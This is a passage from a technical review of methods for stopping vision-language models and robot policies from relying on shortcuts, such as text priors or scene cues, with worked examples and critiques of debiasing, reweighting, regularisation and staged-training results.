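| Valid and same-domain wrong | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 53.8% |
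| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Valid images with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |

Training a model to decline when the image was blank did not teach it to decline when the image was wrong. Training on refusals in general did not help much either. When the refusals came from unanswerable questions about valid images, the model could learn from the text when to refuse. TIDE uses the same text in all four versions, so only the image can determine the response, the same principle as balancing. Wrong images chosen at random worked about as well as TIDE's structured choice.

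The second stage alone also did about as well as the full method. On these development questions, it had an overall mirage rate of 6.1% and a false refusal rate of 22.2%, compared with 6.0% and 29.2% for the two stages together. On MMStar, the full method did modestly better, at 5.2% against 7.3%. A developer with limited time could reasonably skip the contrast stage.

An alternative to further training is to add a detector that blocks questions whose image doesn't match. The best simple detector reached the same mirage rate of 6.0%, with 25.8% false refusals. But a detector can only discard answers, and 38.4% of valid questions got a correct answer, compared with 45.4% after TIDE and 55.2% from the original model without a detector. The detector was also applied to the model that already had the lowest mirage rate of the ten.

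Learning to decline doesn't teach a model to read a valid image more carefully. To pass TIDE's tests on a question about a banana's colour, a model must notice whether the image shows a banana, but it can still answer "yellow" whenever one is present. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on visual details, TIDE scored 56.7% and the original model 56.2%, a difference well within sampling error. To correct the colour shortcut as well, a training set would need paired images of yellow and green bananas alongside the blank and mismatched images.

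## Changing the supervised loss

If new examples are hard to collect or make, a developer can keep the training set and change how the loss scores answers. Several methods train a second, deliberately biased model that relies only on the shortcut, and reward the main model little for predicting what the biased model already predicts. Others give more weight to examples where the shortcut fails. A newer method penalises the model when fine-tuning changes its predictions when the evidence is withheld.

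Most of the methods that use biased models or weights date from 2019 to 2021. Researchers tested them mainly on classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers. The results are therefore better evidence of how such corrections work and go wrong than of how much they would help a current VLM.

### Training alongside a biased model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, assume that the developer already knows what the shortcut is. Their procedure has three steps:

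1. Train a biased model on the shortcut alone. For visual question answering, it received only the type of question, such as "What color is".
2. Freeze the biased model and train the main model so that their combined prediction fits the demonstrated answers.
3. Discard the biased model and use the main model by itself.

The simplest way to combine the two is a product of experts, which multiplies their probabilities. If the main model gives answer $a$ the probability $p(a)$ and the biased model gives it $b(a)$, the combined probability is

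$$\hat p(a) = \frac{p(a)\,b(a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,b(a')}$$

and the loss is $-\ln \hat p(y)$ for the demonstrated answer $y$. Suppose the biased model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 for every banana, and the main model currently gives the right colour 0.8 on both a yellow banana and a green one:

| | Yellow banana (easy) | Green banana (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability for the right colour | 0.80 | 0.80 |
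| Biased model's probability for the right colour | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Combined probability | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Loss with the product | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| Push on the main model's score, ordinary loss | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Push on the main model's score, product | 0.01 | 0.83 |

The main model learns almost nothing from the yellow banana, because the biased model already predicts yellow. The green banana has more than 60 times as much effect on the main model.

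Copying the shortcut now raises the loss. Under ordinary cross-entropy, a model that ignores the image and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 averages a loss of 0.199 nats, compared with 0.693 for a model with no preference. With the product, the model with no preference has a loss of 0.199 and the one that favours yellow has a loss of 0.297, because the combined prediction counts the base rate twice.

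The multiplication follows Bayes' rule, with the biased model supplying the prior and the main model the evidence. If a model can read the colour in blurred photographs correctly 80% of the time, the main model should learn to give the colour it reads a probability of 0.8. Used without the biased model, it would be right 80% of the time in both the shop and the warehouse.

The product doesn't create a new incentive to use the image, though. With the biased model in place, using the image can still lower the average loss by at most 0.199 nats, the same conditional mutual information as before. The average push on the connection between pixels and answer also starts at only 0.095, as it does for a model that has already learned the base rate. So gradient starvation remains even though the product removes the reward for the shortcut. Clark and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem: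 examples that the biased model handles well contribute little, which in effect shrinks the training set.

### Learned-Mixin+H

The product assumes that, once the answer is known, the shortcut gives no further information about the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues built a dataset that breaks this assumption. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a token that usually indicated the label, and a second token that marked the examples where the first was random. The main model learned to recognise those examples and cancel out the biased model's prediction. When used alone, it therefore went against the random token, giving the label that token suggested an average probability of 22.5%, while a model that ignored the token would have given it a third.

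Learned-Mixin addresses this by letting the main model decide how far to trust the biased one on each input $x$:

$$\hat p(a) \propto p(a)\; b(a)^{\,g(x)}$$

The main model computes the non-negative weight $g(x)$ from its last hidden layer. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary product, and a weight of 0 removes the biased model's influence. On the artificial data, the weight fell to zero where the token was random and averaged 1.9 elsewhere. The suggested label received about a third of the probability, which is the correct share.

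But the main model can now escape the correction by setting the weight to zero everywhere and learning the shortcut itself. Learned-Mixin+H discourages this with a penalty on the entropy of the biased model's weighted prediction. The penalty is highest when the weight is zero, because that prediction is then uniform. In the banana example, with the penalty strength of 0.36 that the researchers used for visual question answering, the numbers are:

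| Weight $g$ | Biased model's weighted probability for "yellow" | Entropy penalty | Total loss, yellow banana | Total loss, green banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.52 |

A high weight is best for the yellow banana and a low weight for the green one. The trained models roughly followed this pattern. Learned-Mixin used a weight of 5.61 for "How many animals?", where the answer was the typical "2", and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the answer was 17. Adding the entropy penalty raised the weight for the bird question to 1.95.

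On VQA-CP v2, where the common answers differ between the training and test sets, the product raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%. Learned-Mixin reached 48.7% and Learned-Mixin+H reached 52.1%. The 52.1% is probably too high, because the researchers had no suitable development data and chose the penalty strength using the test set.

The size of the gain also depends on how precisely the developer can describe the shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested reading comprehension on passages with an added misleading sentence, which never repeated numbers or pronouns from the question. Learned-Mixin+H raised the score from 42.5 to 51.8 when the biased model was built using this fact, and to 48.3 when it wasn't. On ordinary passages, the score fell from 80.6 to 75.9 with the first biased model and to 74.1 with the second.

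### RUBi and CF-VQA

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) train the two models together in *RUBi*. A branch that receives only the question produces a mask, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. They multiply the main model's scores by this mask before computing the loss. In their example, the mask lowers the loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises it on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. They remove the branch after training. RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 47.1%.

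*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) argues that removing the question branch also discards useful context, such as the fact that "what color" calls for a colour. Its method, CF-VQA, keeps the branch and subtracts its effect when the model answers. As a simplified example, suppose that for a picture of a green banana, the full model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.6 and "green" 0.4, while the question alone gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Subtracting the question-only log probabilities from the full model's leaves −0.46 for "yellow" and 2.08 for "green", so the model answers "green". With the same base model as RUBi, CF-VQA reached 55.1%.

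The subtraction needs an assumption about how the model would score answers with no input. Niu and colleagues assume it would score all answers equally. When they used the training set's answer frequencies instead, accuracy fell to 38.1%, slightly below that of the uncorrected model.

### Training on the worst group

Sometimes a developer can label the shortcut in every training example. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses these labels to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

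$$L(\theta) = \max_k \; \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in \text{group } k} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $n_k$ is the size of group $k$. A group usually combines an answer with a value of the shortcut feature. In Waterbirds, two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

For the bananas, the groups are yellow and green. A model that always gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 on yellow bananas and 3.00 on green ones, so its group DRO loss is 3.00. A model that ignores the image gets its lowest group DRO loss, 0.693, by giving each colour 0.5. This is also the lowest loss it could get on a balanced training set.

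*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives each group a weight during training. Each update increases a group's weight exponentially with its loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the banana groups start with equal weights and the step size is 0.1, one update using both losses changes the weights to 0.43 for yellow and 0.57 for green. The model then learns more from green bananas until the losses even out.

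This fails when a network can memorise its training set, because its training loss is then close to zero in every group. In a CelebA task, models had to recognise blond hair, and there were few examples of blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. With much stronger weight decay, it was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training.

The experiment closest to SFT used BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Stronger weight decay didn't help, but stopping early did. The worst group's accuracy was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ordinary training. A developer using group DRO on a large model would probably also need to limit the number of passes through the data.

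### Just Train Twice

Labelling every example is expensive, so *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) uses a model's mistakes instead. The method trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples several times. If the first model answers "yellow" for all 100 bananas, its mistakes are the five green ones. Including each one 19 times gives 95 bananas of each colour.

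Just Train Twice (JTT) closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO on average, as measured by accuracy on the worst group:

| | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Overall accuracy fell on all four datasets, most of all on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

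The mistakes are only a rough guide to the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds made up just 19.1% of the mistakes. When Liu and colleagues replaced each mistake with a random example from the same group, accuracy on the worst group changed by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the balance of the groups, and which examples it picks from each group seems to matter little.

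JTT still needs some labels, because the developer uses them to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds was only 62.5%. A labelled validation set of 119 images was enough to avoid this, but with half as many images, worst-group accuracy was only 76.0%.

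For a VLM, the mistakes of a text-only model might be a better starting point than those of a briefly trained one. They would identify examples where the text alone leads to the wrong answer, though some of these would be mislabeled, and repeating those in training would do harm.

### Finding shortcut examples by their gradients

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, propose Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training (SART), which looks for shortcuts in the gradients of individual examples. It requires a validation set on which the shortcut does not work, and uses two measurements:

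- $A$ is the cosine similarity between an example's gradient and the average validation gradient. A low value means that learning from the example does little for the validation set, or harms it.
- $R$ is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the final answer, with the rest coming from the reasoning steps before it.

With the settings used in the experiments, each example gets a score $S$ and a weight $w$:

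$$S = \max(0,\; 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\; R - 0.5), \qquad w = e^{-3S}$$

An example with $A = -0.1$ and $R = 0.8$ scores 0.7 and keeps 12% of its weight. SART also edits the gradients of suspect examples. It halves the part that comes from the answer if $R$ is above 0.5, and removes the part that lies along the validation gradient if $A$ is below 0.3. The removal makes sense when $A$ is negative, because the example's gradient then opposes the validation gradient, but when $A$ is between 0 and 0.3, the formula removes the part that agrees with the validation gradient.

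The experiments were very small. Cao and colleagues used a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, about 2,000 times fewer than a 7-billion-parameter VLM, and three artificial datasets with 2,000 training examples each. In one dataset, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but 70% of the training data followed the simpler rule that the first number is at least 5. Average accuracy on test examples where the dataset's simple rule gives the wrong answer was 19.4% with ordinary training, 19.0% with JTT, 36.0% with group DRO and 87.9% with SART.

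This is weak evidence that SART would help a large model. The 500 validation examples follow the true rule, so they give SART a lot of information about the right answer, and the comparison lacks the obvious baseline of adding them to the training set. The results are also inconsistent, because the same settings gave 87.9% in the main comparison and 74.2% in the hyperparameter search. $R$ would not help with visual questions that have one-word answers, because it always equals 1 when there are no reasoning steps.

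### Language Bias Regularization

Chen and Li take a different approach with Language Bias Regularization (LBR), which needs neither a biased model nor labels for the shortcut. It penalises any change in how probable the demonstrated answer $y$ is when the model has the instruction $x$ but not the image $v$:

$$L(\theta) = -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x, v) + \alpha \left|\, \ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right|, \qquad \alpha = 10^{-5}$$

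The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The logarithm in the second is their measure of language bias, relative to the reference model. Training works as follows:

1. Before training, run the reference model on every instruction and answer without the image, and store the log-probabilities.
2. At each training step, run the current model with the image and compute the ordinary loss.
3. Run it again without the image and compare the result with the stored value.
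4. Add the absolute difference, multiplied by $\alpha$, to the loss.

The second pass is shorter than the first because it contains no image patches. Storing the reference values means only one model has to be in memory. Chen and Li report that memory use barely changes and training time increases slightly.

Suppose the reference model, without an image, gives each banana colour a probability of 0.5. If SFT raises "yellow" to 0.95, the absolute difference in log-probability is 0.64 on yellow bananas and 2.30 on green ones, or 0.72 on average. With a weight of $10^{-5}$, this average adds only 0.000007 to a loss of 0.199.

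It is surprising that such a small weight has any effect, because in the formula a token's push without the image is at most a hundred-thousandth of its maximum push with the image. But when Chen and Li tracked text-only probabilities during training, $\alpha$ clearly controlled how much those probabilities changed, and the effect became negligible only at $\alpha = 10^{-7}$. The way the code averages the two terms over tokens and examples may explain this.

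However, a good reason to keep the weight low is that LBR makes it harder for the model to learn not just the shortcut but also harmless things, such as the right format.

### The alternatives to LBR

Chen and Li compared LBR with three other penalties on LLaVA-1.5-7B, choosing a separate weight for each:

| | MME | ScienceQA | MMStar | OCRBench | TextVQA | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
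| No penalty | 1490 | 66.8 | 33.6 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 110.6 |
| LBR | 1525 | 69.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 112.1 |
| Average change per token | 1493 | 69.2 | 33.8 | 32.0 | 45.9 | 112.5 |
| KL penalty | 1469 | 69.8 | 33.3 | 31.2 | 45.5 | 110.7 |
| Contrast between gains | 1501 | 69.9 | 33.8 | 31.7 | 45.6 | 111.8 |

The second penalty divides the change by the length of the answer, so long answers no longer count for more. The KL penalty approximates KL divergence as $e^d - d - 1$, where $d$ is the reference model's text-only log-probability minus the current model's. It stays small for small changes but grows very quickly if the answer becomes less probable than before.

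The contrast rewards the model when the demonstrated answer gains more probability with the image than without it. In principle this is the best target, because format improvements that help equally in both cases cancel out. The contrast scored highest on ScienceQA but slightly below LBR on the other five benchmarks. LBR had the best overall results, but most of the differences are small enough that another training run might reorder the methods.

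### What LBR changed

Chen and Li tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 16 benchmarks, and LBR raised 14 of the scores. Most of the gains were below one point. The largest changes in accuracy were on ScienceQA, which has school science questions, VizWiz, which has photographs and questions from blind people, and MMMU:

| | Ordinary SFT | With LBR |
|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 50.1 | 54.0 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.4 |
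| MMMU | 35.7 | 37.2 |
| GQA (questions about the contents of scenes) | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| ChartQA | 17.1 | 17.3 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.2 | 65.9 |
| RealWorldQA | 55.4 | 54.9 |

The gain on VizWiz seems fairly robust, since LLaVA-NEXT-3B also improved, from 50.5 to 54.5. The gain on ScienceQA was only 0.6 points for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 0.4 for LLaVA-NEXT-3B. Changing the data had a larger effect on VizWiz than changing the loss. Adding 160,000 human-written captions raised the 7B model's score to 57.6 without LBR and 59.9 with it.

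Higher scores don't establish that the model relied less on text, because all these benchmarks supply the image. Hallucination benchmarks test this more directly by measuring whether a model describes things that are not in the image. LBR improved those results only modestly. The share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 54.7% to 52.2% on Object HalBench, and the hallucination rate fell from 59% to 57% on MMHalBench.

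Chen and Li reply that these benchmarks are poor at detecting the problem. Object HalBench compares the objects in a description with a list that may be incomplete. In one of their examples, the list contained only "orange" and "person", so the method would count a real stove and a real bottle as hallucinations. MMHalBench uses a language model to judge the response by comparing it with written annotations, and this judge doesn't see the image.

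They therefore had three people check detailed descriptions of 100 images for six kinds of error, such as wrong objects, numbers or actions. The ordinary model made 155 errors and the LBR model made 121, although its descriptions were slightly longer. This 22% reduction is encouraging, but it is only about twice the standard error if the errors are independent, and Chen and Li do not say whether the annotators knew which model had written each description. Their criticism of the automatic benchmarks also does not fully explain LBR's small gains, because the penalty they use in preference training produced much larger gains on the same benchmarks.

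### What the developer must know in advance

LBR requires much less knowledge of the shortcut than the older methods do. The developer only has to know that the image should determine the answer. Nobody has identified the regularity in the wording of Shin and colleagues' video questions, so a developer could apply LBR to them but could not label groups. The developer could also use a product of experts, since a model trained on the questions and options alone could learn the regularity without anyone naming it.

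LBR needs a reference model that has not yet learned the shortcut, because it leaves inherited priors in place. A product of experts can reduce both inherited and newly learned priors, provided the biased model captures them, because a main model that already favours yellow makes the combined prediction overconfident.

If the question says only "animal", neither LBR nor a question-only model would correct the error on the four-eared rabbit, because the shortcut wouldn't appear in text-only predictions. In principle, the developer could train a biased model on images with the ears hidden and use that in the product, but they would need to know which part of each image matters.

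### When the correction is too strong

A biased model with too much weight can teach the main model the opposite of the shortcut. Take the blurred bananas again, and suppose Learned-Mixin uses the same weight $g$ for every photograph. The combined prediction has to match the true frequencies in the shop, so the main model learns to compensate for whatever the biased model contributes. This is what the main model would then do by itself:

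| Weight $g$ | Probability of "green" if the banana looks green | Probability of "green" if it looks yellow | Accuracy in the shop | Accuracy in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 1% | 95% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 99% | 83% | 5% | 90% |

With a weight of 2, the model answers "green" whatever the input. If the developer tested the model only in the warehouse, this weight would seem best. The entropy penalty in Learned-Mixin+H encourages such excessive weights, because a higher weight always lowers the penalty. In the reading-comprehension experiment, adding the penalty raised the average weight from 0.13 to 5.16.

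Learned-Mixin+H seems to over-correct on real questions. In the comparison by Niu and colleagues on VQA v2, where training and test answers have similar frequencies, it lowered overall accuracy from 63.5% to 56.4% and accuracy on yes/no questions from 81.2% to 65.1%.

CF-VQA's results on VQA-CP v2 suggest that it has this fault, although Niu and colleagues conclude that it doesn't, because its accuracy on VQA v2 stayed close to that of the base model. The version that reached 55.1% answered 90.6% of yes/no questions correctly on the test set, where the answer frequencies had changed, but only 66.2% on held-out questions with the same frequencies as the training set. A model that had only become better at reading the images should not do so much worse on familiar frequencies, so this one had probably learned to favour whichever answer was less common in training. Accuracy on VQA v2 might not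 reveal this, because that dataset was already balanced and so left less of a prior to over-correct.

A developer should therefore test a corrected model both on data where the regularity holds and on data where it is reversed. Higher accuracy on the reversed data than on the other data is a warning sign. With group DRO, the equivalent sign is a fall in accuracy on the large groups. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on Waterbirds when they set an extra adjustment for small groups too high. Accuracy rose for waterbirds on land but fell for landbirds on land.

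Too much LBR should look more like a failure to learn, because the penalty holds the model close to its predictions from before instruction tuning. The model would probably keep answering in the short descriptive phrases it used at that stage, even when it has the image. Chen and Li found that a larger weight suppresses the growth in text-only probability sooner, but warn that it may constrain the model too much late in training. When they gradually lowered the weight from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$, nine of the 16 scores were higher than with the fixed weight and five were lower. RealWorldQA recovered from 54.9 to 55.6, just above ordinary SFT, but MMBench and MMStar fell back to the scores they had without the penalty.

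## Robot policies that ignore instructions

When each training scene comes with only one task, a robot policy can ignore its instruction, much as a VLM ignores its image. Several recent methods aim to make policies depend on their instructions by changing either the loss or the order of training.

### When the scene reveals the instruction

Let $v$ be the camera images, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the demonstrated action. As with images in a VLM, ignoring the instruction raises the lowest attainable loss by the conditional mutual information, here $I(\ell; a \mid v)$. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the uncertainty about the instruction that the action removes:

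$$I(\ell; a \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v)$$

The penalty for ignoring language is at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. This bound holds because the entropy of a choice among instructions is never negative. Lian and colleagues use it, as does *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

If a scene allows only one task, that uncertainty is zero, and ignoring the instruction adds nothing to the loss. If a scene allows four equally likely tasks, the uncertainty is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. Ignoring the instruction adds that full amount only at a step where the action identifies the task. Suppose two of the tasks begin by grasping a bowl and the other two by grasping a bottle. The grasp narrows four tasks down to two, so ignoring the instruction adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Once the robot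 is holding the bowl over the stove, the image shows which task is under way, and the added loss falls to zero. If only one step in 100 requires a choice among all four tasks, ignoring the instruction raises the average loss per step by 0.014 nats, even though the robot does the wrong task three times out of four.

These figures assume a loss based on log-probabilities. Flow matching uses squared errors, so the argument carries over but the numbers don't.

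Xu and colleagues estimated $H(\ell \mid v)$ by training a classifier to predict the instruction from a random frame. The estimate was $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ nats on a LIBERO dataset of simulated tabletop tasks with ten instructions, and 0.072 nats on their own pick-and-place data with 75 instructions. The second estimate is surprisingly low, given that each scene contained four objects the robot might have to pick up. Later frames reveal the task, and the classifier may also have memorised some scenes.

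### Policies trained without instructions

To see how far the scene alone can take a policy, Lian and colleagues trained one without instructions and compared it with the same architecture trained normally:

| Success rate | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tabletop tasks) | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
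| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In LIBERO Goal, the same arrangement of objects allows several tasks. The benchmark has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a policy would score by picking one at random and carrying it out well. The difference on RoboCasa is small overall but larger on some types of task. The policy without instructions did slightly better on tasks that end with closing a door or drawer (54.0% against 50.3%) but worse on moving objects from a plate (42.0% against 58.5%).

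These results show how much can be inferred from the scenes, but they don't show that the normally trained policy ignores its instructions. That policy scores 97.4% on LIBERO Goal, which shows that it follows instructions when the training data require it.

In a third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on two varied collections of real robot demonstrations. The policy without instructions reached an action loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the normal policy. It almost never succeeded on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark that looks different from the training data. Lian and colleagues treat this as the key evidence for the visual shortcut. But the normal policy succeeded 55.2% of the time on SimplerEnv, so it must have learned something the policy without instructions had not.

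### LangForce's likelihood ratio

LangForce, the method Lian and colleagues propose, aims to reward actions that carry information about the instruction beyond what the scene reveals. It starts from how much the instruction changes the probability of an action, which Bayes' rule lets one rewrite:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(a \mid v, \ell)}{p(a \mid v)} = \ln p(\ell \mid v, a) - \ln p(\ell \mid v)$$

In the scene with four equally likely tasks, this ratio is $\ln 4$ if the action identifies the task and zero if the robot moves the same way regardless of the instruction. In a scene with only one task, it is zero for every policy. Its average over the dataset is again the conditional mutual information, so even a perfect version would add no incentive where the scene determines the task.

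To compute both sides, Lian and colleagues add 64 learnable query tokens to the VLM and pass only the internal states of these tokens to the action expert. Each token in the VLM can use only the tokens before it, so the order of the input determines what the queries can draw on:

- In the vision-only branch, the order is images, queries, instruction, so the queries have no access to the instruction.
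- In the full branch, the order is images, instruction, queries, so they have access to both.

The branches share their weights, and the robot runs only the full branch. The total loss is

$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{full}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{vision}} - 0.1\,R, \qquad R = \ln p(\ell \mid v, q) - \mathrm{sg}\big[\ln p(\ell \mid v)\big]$$

$L_{\text{full}}$ and $L_{\text{vision}}$ are the flow-matching losses of the two branches, and $q$ is the state of the queries in the vision-only branch. The gradient of $L_{\text{vision}}$ updates only the action expert, so the VLM does not learn the shortcut from this loss. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the term inside it as a constant. Without sg, the model could raise $R$ by becoming worse at predicting the instruction from the scene.

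The $R$ in this loss is not quite the ratio in the theory. The queries in the vision-only branch depend only on the images, so $q$ can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't already in the images. And because the subtracted term is a constant, $R$ has the same gradient as an ordinary loss for predicting the instruction from the images and $q$. In principle, that could even strengthen the link between scene and instruction. The experiments suggest that $R$ helps, but the theory doesn't explain why.

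| Version | Success on SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Normal policy | 55.2% |
| With an extra loss for predicting the instruction from the images | 56.9% |
| With query tokens only | 57.5% |
| Both branches, without $R$ | 61.3% |
| With $R$, but without $L_{\text{vision}}$ | 63.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

Roughly half of the 11.3-point gain came from the queries and the second branch, and the rest from adding $R$. The 66.5% result uses the weights that scored best on SimplerEnv itself, so it is probably a little high. The gain ranged from 2 points for putting a spoon on a towel to 25 points for putting an eggplant in a basket.

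A robot can score higher on SimplerEnv just by grasping better, so the scores don't isolate instruction following. In a test on a real arm, the demonstrations for four vegetables came from the same scene, so the scene did not reveal the task. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts and the normal policy in 71.

Lian and colleagues also measured how well each model predicts LIBERO Goal instructions from the images. The loss was 9.47 nats per token for LangForce and 8.51 for the normal policy. They interpret LangForce's higher loss as a sign that it remains properly uncertain about the task. But assigning equal probability to the ten instructions would give a loss of only 2.30 nats for a whole instruction. Both models predicted the instructions so badly that the difference between them is weak evidence about shortcuts.

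### Learning actions before language

LangForce trains its two branches together. BayesVLA, the method of Xu and colleagues, learns from vision first and adds language later. It writes the policy as a product:

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) \;\propto\; p(a \mid v)\; p(\ell \mid v, a)$$

Suppose a scene contains four objects and the vision-only prior gives each grasp a probability of 0.25. If the instruction "pick up the bowl" has a likelihood of 0.9 given the bowl grasp and 0.05 given each of the others, multiplying the prior by the likelihood and normalizing gives the bowl grasp a probability of 0.86.

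For grasping, BayesVLA uses an existing model to generate grasps and trains a small network to identify which one fits the instruction. For the movement that follows, it trains a trajectory generator on half of the demonstrations without language. It then freezes most of the generator and uses the other half to train new layers that take in the instruction.

Xu and colleagues argue that once the vision-only part is frozen, any further reduction in loss must come from language. This is doubtful, because the new layers also receive image features and could learn a visual shortcut themselves. Their proof also wrongly assumes that an instruction can't add more information to the frozen features than to the full image. It can if the features omit details that reveal the task, and that omission would help BayesVLA. But the generator probably keeps those details, because it learns to predict the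 demonstrated movement from the image.

On its own pick-and-place benchmark, BayesVLA succeeded 84% of the time with familiar objects, against 48% for π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Six months later, *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 84% for π0.5 on the same benchmark, which casts doubt on the comparison.

All five researchers behind APT had worked on BayesVLA, and APT keeps its factorisation but explains the problem differently. An action expert usually starts from random weights. If language adds little information in the training data, the expert learns a visual shortcut and sends harmful gradients back into the VLM. APT therefore first trains half of the expert's layers on images and actions, with the VLM frozen. It then adds the other layers and the instruction input, and trains the whole expert. The vision-only part keeps learning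 in this stage, unlike in BayesVLA.

Four versions of the APT model separate the effect of the first stage from that of protecting the VLM:

| Vision-only stage | VLM during action training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Trained | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| No | Protected from the expert's gradients | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
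| Yes | Protected from the expert's gradients | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Yes | Trained | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

The vision-only first stage improved results in every column, while protecting the VLM had mixed effects. This is good evidence that the action expert's starting point matters. It doesn't show that the first stage avoids visual shortcuts, because a policy trained without instructions can use only vision and the robot's own state.

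### Hiding part of the input

*SCAP* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a vision-only training stage can damage a policy's ability to combine vision and language. To follow "pick up the cup that is the same colour as the plate", a policy needs both the image and the instruction. In the paper's simplified model, the correct action is the product of a visual cue and an instruction cue, each +1 or −1, so neither cue alone predicts the action. The product passes through a gate that is open only while a certain weight is positive. The same weight contributes to an unwanted offset, which training reduces. During vision-only training the product is never available, and reducing the offset can push the weight below zero. The gate then closes and blocks the gradient, so later training with both images and instructions can't reopen it.

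This proves that such damage is possible but doesn't show that it is common, because the researchers deliberately gave one weight both roles. APT's results suggest that real networks often avoid the damage or recover from it.

SCAP instead hides parts of both the image and the instruction. Its first stage freezes the VLM and trains the action expert with a random 30% of the image and instruction tokens set to zero. The second stage trains the whole model on complete inputs.

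The same simplified model shows how this could weaken a shortcut. Suppose a visual cue always agrees with the instruction during training, and the network learns from the visual cue four times as fast as from the instruction. If it trains only on complete inputs, it gives the visual cue a weight of 0.8 and the instruction 0.2, so it follows the visual cue when the two later disagree. If it first trains for a long time with each cue hidden 30% of the time, then trains on complete inputs, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55, so it follows the instruction by a small margin.

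Lin and colleagues tested this by editing the instructions for four simulated tasks while keeping the scenes the same:

| Training | Success, original instruction | Did the old task after the edit | Did the new task after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete inputs | 54.0% | 32.1% | 27.3% |
| Vision only, then complete inputs | 57.2% | 35.2% | 31.1% |
| Language only, then complete inputs | 54.9% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
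| SCAP | 67.2% | 12.2% | 56.5% |

This is more direct evidence than a higher overall success rate, because the tasks share a scene and differ only in their instructions. The vision-first row uses APT's training order in SCAP's architecture, so it doesn't test APT itself. Two rounds of training on complete inputs did worse than SCAP on the main benchmarks, so extra training doesn't explain the gain.

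On a real robot that assembled wooden blocks, SCAP succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts, compared with 38 for vision-first training and 31 for training on complete inputs. SCAP's lead over training on complete inputs is fairly clear, but its lead over vision-first training could be due to chance.

### Scrubbing visual cues

Some visual shortcuts depend on details irrelevant to the task, such as the camera angle or background colour. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) introduces task scrubbing, a method meant to make these cues less useful while the policy learns its actions. It attaches a small classifier to the visual tokens and trains it to identify the task. The classifier minimises its error $L_{\text{task}}$, but the sign of its gradient flips before reaching the visual part of the model. That part therefore minimises $L_{\text{action}} - w\,L_{\text{task}}$,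 so it learns the actions while making the task harder for the classifier to identify.

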